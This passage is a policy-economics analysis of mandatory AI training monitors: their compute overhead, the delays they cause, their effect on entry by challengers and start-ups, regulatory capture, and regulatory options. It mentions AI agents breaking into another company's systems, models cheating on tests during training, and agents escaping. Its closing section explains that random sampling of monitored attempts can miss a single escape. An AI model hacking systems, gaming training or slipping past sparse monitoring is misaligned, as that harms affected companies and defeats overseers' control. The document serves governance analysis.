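Both quarters ended before OpenAI announced its 20% overhead in August, so the wider monitoring cannot explain why funding was so concentrated. A likelier reason is the amount of money the leaders need. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. It concludes from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. A company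 without Anthropic's revenue cannot count on the same treatment from lenders.

Some smaller developers raised large sums in the second quarter. The Chinese language model developers DeepSeek and StepFun raised $7.4 billion and $2.5 billion, and the British research company Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion. Suppose a company with $1.1 billion spent half of it on R&D compute and monitored half of that compute. A 20% overhead on the monitored compute would cost $55 million, or 5% of the money raised, and a founder who can raise $1.1 billion can probably raise another $55 million.

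### The overhead as a delay

A developer that cannot afford more compute can wait until better algorithms reduce the amount it needs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and monitoring multiplies the compute needed by c, the wait in years is

t = ln c / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that g is about 6. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then measures how much less training compute later models needed to reach the same score. With g = 6, a developer whose monitoring has a 20% overhead and covers all of its compute needs 1.2 times the compute and waits ln 1.2 / ln 6 = 0.102 years, or about 37 days. If monitoring covers half of its compute, c is 1.1 and the wait is about 19 days.

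The estimate of g is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from 1 to 50, depending on which family of models they used to measure how much extra compute improves a model. If g were 1, algorithms would not be improving and waiting would never help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60, based on the models that used the least compute to reach each level of capability. That range may be too high, because a few models in the period, such as Grok 3, probably used far more compute than their capability required, which makes their successors look unusually efficient.

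| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Wait if monitoring covers half of compute | Wait if it covers all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32 days | 61 days |
| 6-fold | 19 days | 37 days |
| 16-fold | 13 days | 24 days |
| 60-fold | 8 days | 16 days |

Cheaper chips shorten the wait from 37 days to 32. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly increase in computing per dollar at a factor of about 1.3, and the 32-day figure combines this with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms.

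A developer that has the same overhead every year stays 19 days behind where it would otherwise have been, rather than falling further behind, as long as algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

That condition may not hold if monitoring takes compute away from research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in compute. In the extreme case, where a company's progress depends entirely on its own compute, monitoring delays the company by the time its compute takes to grow enough to make up for the overhead. If its compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, the delay is 25 days (ln 1.1 / ln 4 of a year)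 when monitoring covers half of its compute and 48 days when monitoring covers all of it. A company that can borrow published ideas will have a shorter delay.

Real algorithmic progress is also uneven and usually comes from separate innovations, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer that is 10% short of compute might find a new method next week or wait several months for one.

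A developer with money does not have to wait if someone will sell it chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used 40% and each needed a tenth more, they would need another 4% of the world total, which they could probably get by outbidding other users. Supply would be tighter if the leading developers used most of the world's compute, as Epoch AI thinks they may within a few years. Training and serving customers already compete for the same chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

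### When a few weeks matter

A delay of weeks can be expensive because frontier models go out of date quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only about four months in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's products brought in $6 billion in revenue during those four months and about $2 billion in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the compute that served customers). OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release.

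If monitoring had delayed GPT-5 by 19 days and its successor had still arrived on schedule, OpenAI would have lost about $300 million of gross profit at the average daily rate. A 37-day delay would have cost about $580 million. The actual loss would have been smaller in both cases, because customers would have kept paying for OpenAI's older models during the delay. If every competitor had been delayed equally, their relative positions would not have changed.

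Monitoring would create a smaller capability gap than those that already exist between leading developers. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, a little over four months of progress. Capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of compute, so a developer with 10% less compute for building its model would lose about 0.016 units, or 8% of the distance between the first and tenth models. That loss could change the order of two nearly level models, but it would not push a company out of the leading group.

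### Falling training costs help followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model. Large investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead as others reach their earlier level of performance.

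Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to train a model with some new ability, and a follower has $100 million. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the follower can afford the same ability after ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. By then the leader's $1 billion buys ten times as much effective compute as before, so the follower is still behind by a factor of ten. Monitoring half of the follower's compute at a 20% overhead would add 19 days to the wait, or about 4%.

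The effect on access could be large. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Many of their developers would be following the frontier companies.

A follower may also need less compute for monitoring than the leader did. By the time its models are capable enough for a capability-based rule to apply, other developers will have been monitoring similar models for a year or more. If the overhead had halved by then, the follower's extra wait would be 10 days instead of 19. The follower might also be able to use a monitor more capable than the model being monitored, which a leader working on the best model in existence cannot do. These savings depend on leaders sharing or selling what they have learned.

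Pilz and colleagues' model favours followers by assuming that each developer's spending stays constant and that everyone has equal access to new algorithms. In practice, as they acknowledge, the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some of their best methods secret. The follower in the example could then wait much longer than 15 months, and monitoring would account for an even smaller share of the wait.

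How much a delay harms a follower also depends on what it sells. Once a model is good enough for a task such as recognising a fixed set of voice commands, a better one adds little, so a late arrival can still compete. But in algorithmic trading, a slightly better system can take most of the profit. A 19-day delay should matter little to a company that specialises in areas where the leaders compete less, as Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to do.

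### Whom the overhead could keep out

Monitoring changes a decision to enter only if the expected profit is smaller than the cost of monitoring. For the challenger with $1 billion of compute, that cost was $120 million. If staff and other expenses bring its total spending to $1.5 billion, monitoring adds 8%. This would change investors' minds only if they expected a return between zero and 8% before monitoring. Few forecasts of AI revenue are accurate enough for an investor to tell a return in that range from a loss, and venture investors usually want much more than 8% to take such a risk.

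A start-up that spends nearly all its money on RL training is more likely to be affected. No developer has published what share of its budget goes to RL training, so the number of such start-ups is unknown. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model and spends $100 million on RL training. If 70% of that compute is monitored, as in the earlier example, a 20% overhead adds $14 million. For tasks that involve hacking or long sequences of tool use, the overhead might be 40%. That would add $28 million, equivalent to a 50-day delay at the sixfold rate. The start-up also has to pay the fixed cost of $20 million, and it has no revenue.

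There are also good arguments that monitoring is not a large barrier to entry. The start-up avoided the cost of pretraining, which could easily exceed the $48 million that monitoring costs it at the higher overhead. Monitors can also save money by catching a model that has learned to cheat before it ruins a run. If one run in eight would otherwise have to start again, the developer needs an average of 1/(1 − 1/8) = 1.14 attempts for each success. A monitor that prevented all of these failures would save enough to offset a 14% increase in compute, but not the fixed cost. A start-up that trains its model on mathematics without tools would fall outside a requirement like OpenAI's, so it would pay nothing for monitoring.

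The cost of monitoring is most likely to be decisive for a start-up that trains models to use tools, has tens of millions of dollars or a little over $100 million, and works with a model capable enough to need monitoring. Such a start-up would probably not have reached the frontier on its own, but it might have found a better training method that a larger company would have bought or copied.

### Rivals outside the rule

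A requirement that applied only to training within one country would let foreign developers train without monitors. A government could instead cover every company that sells its models in the country, as the EU does with the AI Act. That works less well for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, a local business that had no part in training the model can run it, and the developer may have no local sales to restrict.

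An exemption from monitoring would give a foreign developer near the frontier an advantage equal to the few weeks by which monitoring delays its rivals. Differences in compute can matter far more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest AI data centre in the world. At the sixfold rate, a developer with 7% of a rival's compute and equally good algorithms would need about 18 months to match the rival's present model. However, Chinese developers can use more compute than this one site provides, and some may rent chips abroad.

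Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than this calculation suggests. Anthropic attributes that to loopholes in American export controls and to large-scale distillation of American models, and argues that stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from restrictions on them, so its explanation needs support from other sources. The explanation also leaves out the Chinese developers' own engineering, such as the sandbox system DeepSeek built for RL training.

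Distillation saves a developer much more than the cost of monitoring. Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on compute to develop a model and $100 million on running monitors, and a rival copies most of the model's ability for $50 million. The rival saves $1.05 billion, and monitoring accounts for less than a tenth of that. Abolishing the leader's monitors would barely change the rival's incentive to copy. A small domestic developer can also distill a model, if the model's terms allow it, and so avoid much of the RL training that would need monitoring.

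A domestic monitoring requirement would expose the challenger to foreign competition more than it would expose the incumbents. The leading American companies can charge for abilities that no free model has yet. A challenger whose first model only roughly matches the best open-weight models competes with products that are free to download, so it cannot easily raise its prices to pay for monitors. Weakening the challenger would do little to protect the incumbents if customers could switch to a foreign model instead. OpenAI already pays for monitoring by choice, so a law would add little to its costs, but the company could no longer cut back on monitoring if a foreign rival caught up.

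## Whether large developers gain from requiring monitoring

Because OpenAI already monitors by choice, a law requiring monitoring would mainly burden competitors that do not. Some critics think the largest AI companies support safety rules for reasons like this. The companies reply that the rules exempt small developers and that, without common rules, careful companies are at a disadvantage against careless ones. A large developer would support a monitoring law under either explanation, so its support is not evidence for one over the other.

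### How a company can gain from a cost it also pays

George Stigler, who proposed the narrower definition of a barrier to entry, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that an industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. Regulatory capture is economists' term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Stigler's evidence included American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, which railways wanted to keep low. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete much. But they also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a legislator concerned only about the roads would have done.

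*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) explains how a large firm can profit from a cost it also has to pay. When its rivals' costs rise, they supply less, which leaves the large firm more customers at any given price. Even if its rivals stay in business, the large firm gains if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its own average cost.

A small example shows how hard this condition is to meet. Suppose two AI companies sell the same service. Nobody buys at $100, and every dollar off the price brings in one more customer. Each company spends $10 to serve a customer and decides how many to serve, given how many the other is serving. Each ends up with 30 customers at a price of $40, making $30 per customer and $900 in total. The table shows what happens if monitoring raises the cost of serving a customer.

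| Who monitors | Added cost, large company | Added cost, rival | Price | Large company's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $40 | $900 | $900 |
| Large company only | $3 | $0 | $41 | $784 | $961 |
| Both, at equal cost | $3 | $3 | $42 | $841 | $841 |
| Both, at three times the cost for the rival | $3 | $9 | $44 | $961 | $625 |

Compared with no monitoring at all, the large company gains only in the bottom row, where the price rises by $4 and its own cost by $3. In this market, it gains only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. By the earlier estimates, monitoring burdens a well-funded challenger only slightly more than the largest company, but the burden is about three times as heavy for a start-up with $100 million of compute. If the cost of serving customers rose in the same proportions, the large company would lose from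 a rule that covered it and the challenger. It could gain at the start-up's expense, but a company that small sells too little to affect the price much.

Monitoring of training may not affect the price, because it is mostly a cost of developing a model and does not change what a company spends to serve one more customer. In that case, the large company gains only if monitoring delays a rival or keeps it out of the market.

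In the toll bridge example, the safety rule costs the first company $20 million. The company earns $225 million if its bridge remains the only one and $100 million if a second is built, so keeping the rival out is worth $125 million. A company that cared only about profit would support the rule if the rule had more than a 16% chance of stopping the second bridge (20/125 = 0.16). Similarly, an AI company might back a monitoring law in the hope of excluding a challenger, even though the law would probably fail to do so.

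Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) adds that commercial supporters of a rule often need moral ones. Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on principle, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked having no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. The theory explains how such a law passes, but it does not show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

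In the AI debate, researchers who resign to warn the public are closest to the Baptists, though some may still own shares in their old employers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, who called such warnings irresponsible, runs Nvidia, and faster AI development requires the chips it sells.

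### The charge against the AI companies

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, by the security researcher Provos (2026), criticised the framework that Anthropic had proposed a month earlier. Provos argued that safety becomes a moat, or a defence against competitors, when the law makes an incumbent's existing safety programme a condition of releasing a model. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists, while a newcomer would have to start from nothing. In his view, the framework's thresholds leave start-ups free to experiment, but a well-funded challenger would cross them at about the time it became a serious threat. He added that approved evaluators, law firms and sellers of compliance services would profit too, and that customers would pay more if the rules delayed cheaper models.

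Provos was writing a month before OpenAI published its 20% estimate, and he was discussing permission to release models, not the compute that monitors use. The competitors he had most in mind sell access to open-weight models at low prices. Z.ai charged $4.40 for a million tokens of output from its GLM 5.2 model, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. If monitoring raised Z.ai's price by 9%, roughly what it would have added to the company's expenses in early 2025, GLM would cost $4.80, still less than a tenth of Fable's price. An increase of that size would do little to protect Anthropic's margins. A legal power to keep GLM out of the American market might do more, but Provos points out that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

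David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, made a similar complaint in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and damaging start-ups. In August 2026 he objected to any regulatory agency for AI, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune (2026). A queue could badly hurt a challenger, which would be spending investors' money while it waited. But a duty to monitor would create a queue only if an agency had to approve the monitors before training could begin.

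Amodei has defended Anthropic by citing SB 53, which he says exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. That slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller companies above the compute threshold still have some duties. Anthropic also says that it objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, California's earlier bill, and that it tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies while favouring smaller ones.

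Few ten-person start-ups would come near any of the cost thresholds, so these exemptions are a good answer to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon*, which argued that rules written for a company of Anthropic's size are barriers to entry because a ten-person start-up could not comply. The exemptions are a weaker answer to Provos, because the spending test in Anthropic's own framework would cover a challenger even if it had no revenue.

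Others suspect the companies because of the timing. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026), a Tom's Hardware feature, observed that large American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage. The timing fits a commercial motive, but the warnings could also be a response to the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first model with critical hacking ability, which came in the same months. A monitoring law would also do little to hold back Chinese developers, since it would not apply to training in China. The suspicion makes more sense for proposals to restrict open-weight models.

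In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez accepted that AI needs rules and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere would benefit from lighter rules, as Anthropic might from heavier ones, but Cohere is also the kind of company that critics fear the rules would exclude.

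Opposition to a safety law does not show that the law would harm small developers. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes opponents who were not persuaded by the argument that a bill placed no restrictions in practice on open models and imposed expensive requirements on the leading closed developers. Their objection must have rested at least partly on something else, such as fear of how a hostile official might use the law.

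### The disadvantage of monitoring alone

Companies that support common rules argue that the first company to be careful is put at a competitive disadvantage. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and others that calls a race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company believes it is in its own interest not to. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also sees commercial pressure as a cause of such a race.

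In the table, a large company that monitors alone makes $784 while its rival makes $961. A law that imposed the same cost on both would raise the large company's profit to $841 without keeping anyone out of the market. A law that cost the rival three times as much as the large company would raise the large company's profit to $961. A company that already monitors therefore has a reason to support either law.

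The disadvantage is probably modest, about 19 days by the earlier estimate for a developer that monitors half of its compute. The developer recovers part of that if the monitors catch cheating that would have spoiled a training run, or if customers prefer a company they trust. OpenAI evidently found the disadvantage bearable, since it accepted the overhead in August, before any law required it.

That decision is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants monitoring only to burden others. A company with that aim could have lobbied for a law first and paid for monitors later. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI needed better controls whatever it hoped to get from legislators.

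OpenAI's promise not to pass the cost on to customers is also ambiguous. A company that cared about safety and could afford to absorb the cost would do so. Economic theory also predicts that a company would absorb a research cost, because such a cost does not change the most profitable price. And if OpenAI keeps its prices down, a challenger cannot recover its own monitoring costs by raising prices.

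The exclusion and levelling explanations are especially hard to separate because they concern the same competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor much of their own work, so a common rule would change little in the competition between them and would mainly affect companies that do not yet monitor. It would remove an unfair advantage from the large companies in that group and raise the cost of entry for the new ones.

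### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could write such rules without a legislature. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three companies had begun discussing a standards body before September 12, when Amodei called for coordinated testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two.

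Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. The reported tasks do not include monitoring during training, though the body could add it.

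The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and most American brokers that deal with the public have to join it. A voluntary AI body without government oversight could not force a challenger to do anything, but it could still make entry harder if banks, insurers or government departments bought only from certified developers. The founders might also write a standard around their own systems. If the standard required round-the-clock response teams like OpenAI's, a newcomer would need about 13 people just to staff the posts.

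It is uncertain whether the companies prefer private rules to public ones. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the heads of all three published plans for outside testing and a single body to set standards, but disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Rivals can ignore a private standard, so a company would usually want legally binding rules whether it only wanted to exclude rivals or feared being undercut by them.

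### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Amodei also asked for an exception to antitrust law so that competitors could agree to slow down. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for this purpose, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

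Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that firms which want both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (quoted in Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking for himself and named no company. His objection is strongest against the combination of a barrier and an exemption, because it would remove two protections for customers. Incumbents could coordinate instead of competing with one another, and newcomers could not freely enter to take customers who are tired of waiting. Either measure alone would leave customers some protection.

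From outside the administration, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Washington Monthly published the article as part of its coverage of monopoly.

Supporters of some legal protection worry that companies will avoid even harmless cooperation. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case might stop companies from reducing catastrophic risk through joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. Lawfare suggests a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which cooperation is lawful, perhaps modelled on the exemption that already lets companies share information about cybersecurity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives companies more room for collective safety work than the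 debate suggests.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, such as the Justice Department's letters on whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court rejected public safety as a defence. Courts might also reject that defence from AI companies that agreed to slow down on the grounds that faster development is dangerous.

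Guidance would also fill a gap. According to the Mercatus Center, the agencies have withdrawn their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors and asked in February 2026 whether to write new ones.

A developer needs no antitrust exemption to monitor its own training, and OpenAI has done so without one. An agreement between companies to use similar monitors would raise fewer legal problems than an agreement to slow down, because each company could still develop models as fast as its compute allowed. An agreed slowdown might help smaller competitors if it did not bind them. Anthropic says the slowdown it prefers would restrain only the most capable models and let other developers catch up. Customers would face a greater risk if companies also used the talks to agree on prices or investment levels.

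### Evidence about motive and evidence about effect

A rule's effect depends on its threshold, the monitoring overhead and the challenger's other costs, not on the motives of the companies that support it. A company that sincerely feared accidents could burden a challenger by supporting a $1 billion spending test. One that hoped to weaken rivals could support SB 53 and then find that they fell below its revenue threshold. Motive matters mainly because it may predict which details a company will fight for once a bill is being written.

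Large developers' lobbying over thresholds may show whether they want to burden smaller competitors. Anthropic raised its suggested revenue cutoff fivefold, which makes no sense if it was trying to burden small companies. But it left its suggested spending cutoff almost unchanged while its own spending grew, so that cutoff now covers companies much smaller relative to Anthropic. Legislators could learn more about developers' motives by offering a spending cutoff of $5 billion, meant to cover only the largest developers. A company that only wanted equal treatment with its main competitors would lose little by accepting. A company that refused would need to show that developers spending less than $5 billion were dangerous too.

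Another clue is whether an incumbent asks to exempt models it has already trained, including their use inside the company. Such an exemption would give it an advantage that no newcomer could have.

How a company shares its monitors could also be evidence of why it wants monitoring required. In the example above, suppose the large company sold its monitoring tools to its rival at cost, and this cut the rival's added cost from $9 to $3. The large company's profit would fall from $961 to $841. A company trying to exclude rivals would not accept that loss, but one that mainly wanted others to monitor might. Refusing to share is harder to interpret, because details of a monitor could help an attacker evade it. Charging a high price is more suspicious, since it does nothing for security. OpenAI has published a general description of its system, which helps other developers somewhat but does not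 give them a working monitor.

Large developers' positions on public monitoring tools may be the best evidence of their motives. A company worried about careless competitors should welcome an offer by a government or charity to build monitors that any developer could use, because those competitors would have fewer excuses. A company that profited from its competitors' difficulties would have reason to oppose the offer, or to insist that only its own kind of monitor met the standard. The founders of the new standards body will face a similar choice when it decides how to charge for its work. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, including for the compute needed in large-scale testing. Gomez's cartel accusation would be much weaker if the founders paid in proportion to their size and gave smaller developers a real vote, but flat fees and a board controlled by the three founders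 would support it.

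## How regulators can weigh and reduce the cost of entry

The fifth premise, that developers cannot cheaply reduce the cost of monitoring, depends partly on regulators. They choose what to require, and governments can pay for some of the tools. A start-up with $100 million of compute could cut its spending on monitoring from 30% of that budget to 9% if it had a free shared monitor and permission to check only half of the work it would otherwise monitor. Its models would then get less scrutiny, so regulators have to weigh safety against competition.

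### Harm to outsiders and harm to customers

When a training run goes wrong, much of the damage can fall on outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, yet it had to work out how those models had broken in. It used a Chinese AI model to do so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and the OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) accepts externalities as a good reason to regulate.

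Small companies run their models less, so they should have fewer accidents, but a single break-in can do as much damage at a small developer as at a large one.

Keeping companies out of the market does harm too. Customers pay more and wait longer for better products. A hospital that depends on one of three suppliers has little choice if that supplier raises its price or withdraws a model. In principle, a regulator should require a developer to monitor if

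e × D > C + L

where D is the damage to outsiders expected each year without monitors, e is the fraction of it that monitors prevent, C is the cost of monitoring, and L is what customers lose from weaker competition. For the start-up, C is $30 million. If monitors prevented half the damage and customers lost $10 million a year (both invented figures), the rule would be worthwhile when expected damage exceeded $80 million a year. Nobody can estimate D well, least of all when it includes a small chance of catastrophe. But whatever D is, cheaper monitoring makes it reasonable to cover more developers.

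A new competitor may also add to the danger. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race to develop advanced AI. Gan (2026) tries to measure the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which each company gains from finishing first but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. When two companies compete, they put 11% of their compute into making AI more capable. The share rises to 50% with three companies and to 95%, the most the model allows, with four or five. Three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on research compute would extend that to 69 months.

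These results depend on assumptions. Gan fitted the model so that three companies would choose a speed of 50%, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed from an example by the AI Futures Project. If that chance is 25% instead, the race for commercial leadership explains less of the danger. The model also covers only frontier companies, so it is relevant to a well-funded challenger but hardly at all to a start-up that adapts an open-weight model.

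### Existing procedures for the trade-off

Governments already have procedures for reviewing rules that protect the public but restrict competition. In 2009 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommended that its members look for policies that unduly restrict competition and replace them with less restrictive ones. Under the OECD's toolkit, officials first go through a short checklist, then carry out a full assessment only if the answers raise serious concerns.

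UK government guidelines use four such questions. The first is whether a measure directly or indirectly limits the number or range of suppliers. Singapore's competition agency, CCCS, asks in its *Competition Impact Assessment Checklist* whether a policy would significantly raise the cost of entry. A monitoring rule that adds $120 million to a challenger's $1 billion compute bill would lead to a full assessment under either test.

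The full assessment compares the rule with alternatives that would achieve the same aim. The OECD advises officials to do this well before a rule is nearly final. It cites 15 American regulatory analyses that cost $10 million and led to changes worth an estimated $10 billion. The final step in the OECD's related *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit* is to weigh a policy's benefits against its distortion of competition. For monitoring, this step is the hardest because officials would have to compare higher prices, which they can measure, with accidents that may never happen.

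The US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires a federal agency to publish an analysis of the burden and describe less costly alternatives when it proposes a rule that would significantly affect a substantial number of small organisations. The Act's examples include later deadlines, simpler requirements, performance standards instead of design standards, and exemptions. The agency doesn't have to choose the cheapest alternative, but it has to explain its choice.

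The Act might do little for AI start-ups. An agency can skip the analysis by certifying that a rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of small organisations, and it might be able to certify a rule on models near the frontier because few start-ups train them. The Act also binds only federal agencies, so Congress could write a costly requirement into a statute without an analysis, and neither California nor the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have to publish one.

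### Choosing what to require

Regulators could require results instead of prescribing methods. A rule that fixed monitoring overhead at 20% would make a developer with better classifiers pay for compute it didn't need. Under a results-based rule, a regulator could plant simulated attacks in a training run and require the monitors to catch them. If a monitor caught all of 60 randomly chosen attacks, the regulator could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind, because a monitor that missed 5% would pass only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). This approach mainly lowers the proportional cost, since developers can look for the cheapest system that passes, but the test itself is a fixed cost. The main weakness of the approach is that a real attack may look nothing like the planted ones.

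One voluntary agreement already lets companies choose how to monitor their models. In late September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. As Gan notes, the accord has no penalties. It also doesn't specify how much compute companies must use, and challengers that haven't signed have no duties under it.

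AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests regulating risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government might allow no more than a 1% existential risk per company per month. In the version in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company at the limit slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research.

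If regulators set a risk ceiling for each company, the total risk can rise whenever a new one enters. With three companies each running a 1% monthly risk, the chance of disaster within a year is 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶). A fourth company raises it to 38%. To keep the total at 30%, the regulator would have to lower everyone's ceiling to about 0.75%, so incumbents could argue against admitting a newcomer on safety grounds. The AI Futures Project also concedes that a hostile government could misuse such subjective assessments, a particular worry for a company without lawyers or political allies.

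**Capability triggers.** A developer can avoid both kinds of cost if monitoring begins only when its model shows a dangerous ability. IFP, an American think tank, proposes such thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Companies that cross one would move resources to other work. However, a model may cross a threshold between tests without being detected. A regulator could require cheap tests at set points in a training run and make the developer pause training if the model fails one before the monitors are ready.

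A capability trigger will also cover more small developers as known capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this decline in cost. Provos objects that the range of covered companies "expands by design" under Anthropic's plan to move from a compute threshold to a capability test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a compute threshold can keep the burden on small developers lower.

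Regulators could phase in monitoring requirements by giving new companies a grace period. This postpones the fixed cost, and a company that fails during the grace period never pays it. Suppose a new company must spend $80 million up front on detectors and isolation, and has a 50% chance of failing within two years. A two-year grace period would reduce its expected cost to $40 million. But the company would train its first model without monitoring, which may be when its staff are least experienced.

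A phase-in can also favour incumbents. The EU AI Act gave providers until August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025, but its duties applied to new models from the start. A grace period that began when a company first came under a rule would give newcomers the same time to adjust.

**Sampling.** Developers could check a random part of their monitored inference, which lowers the proportional cost. If monitors watch a fraction q of all attempts and a model misbehaves in n of them, the chance of watching at least one is

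1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Monitoring a random half of a model's attempts gives a 97% chance of catching at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in five of them, but only a 50% chance of catching a single escape. Sampling therefore suits problems that a model tends to repeat, such as cheating on tests, but is a poor defence against an agent that needs to escape only once.

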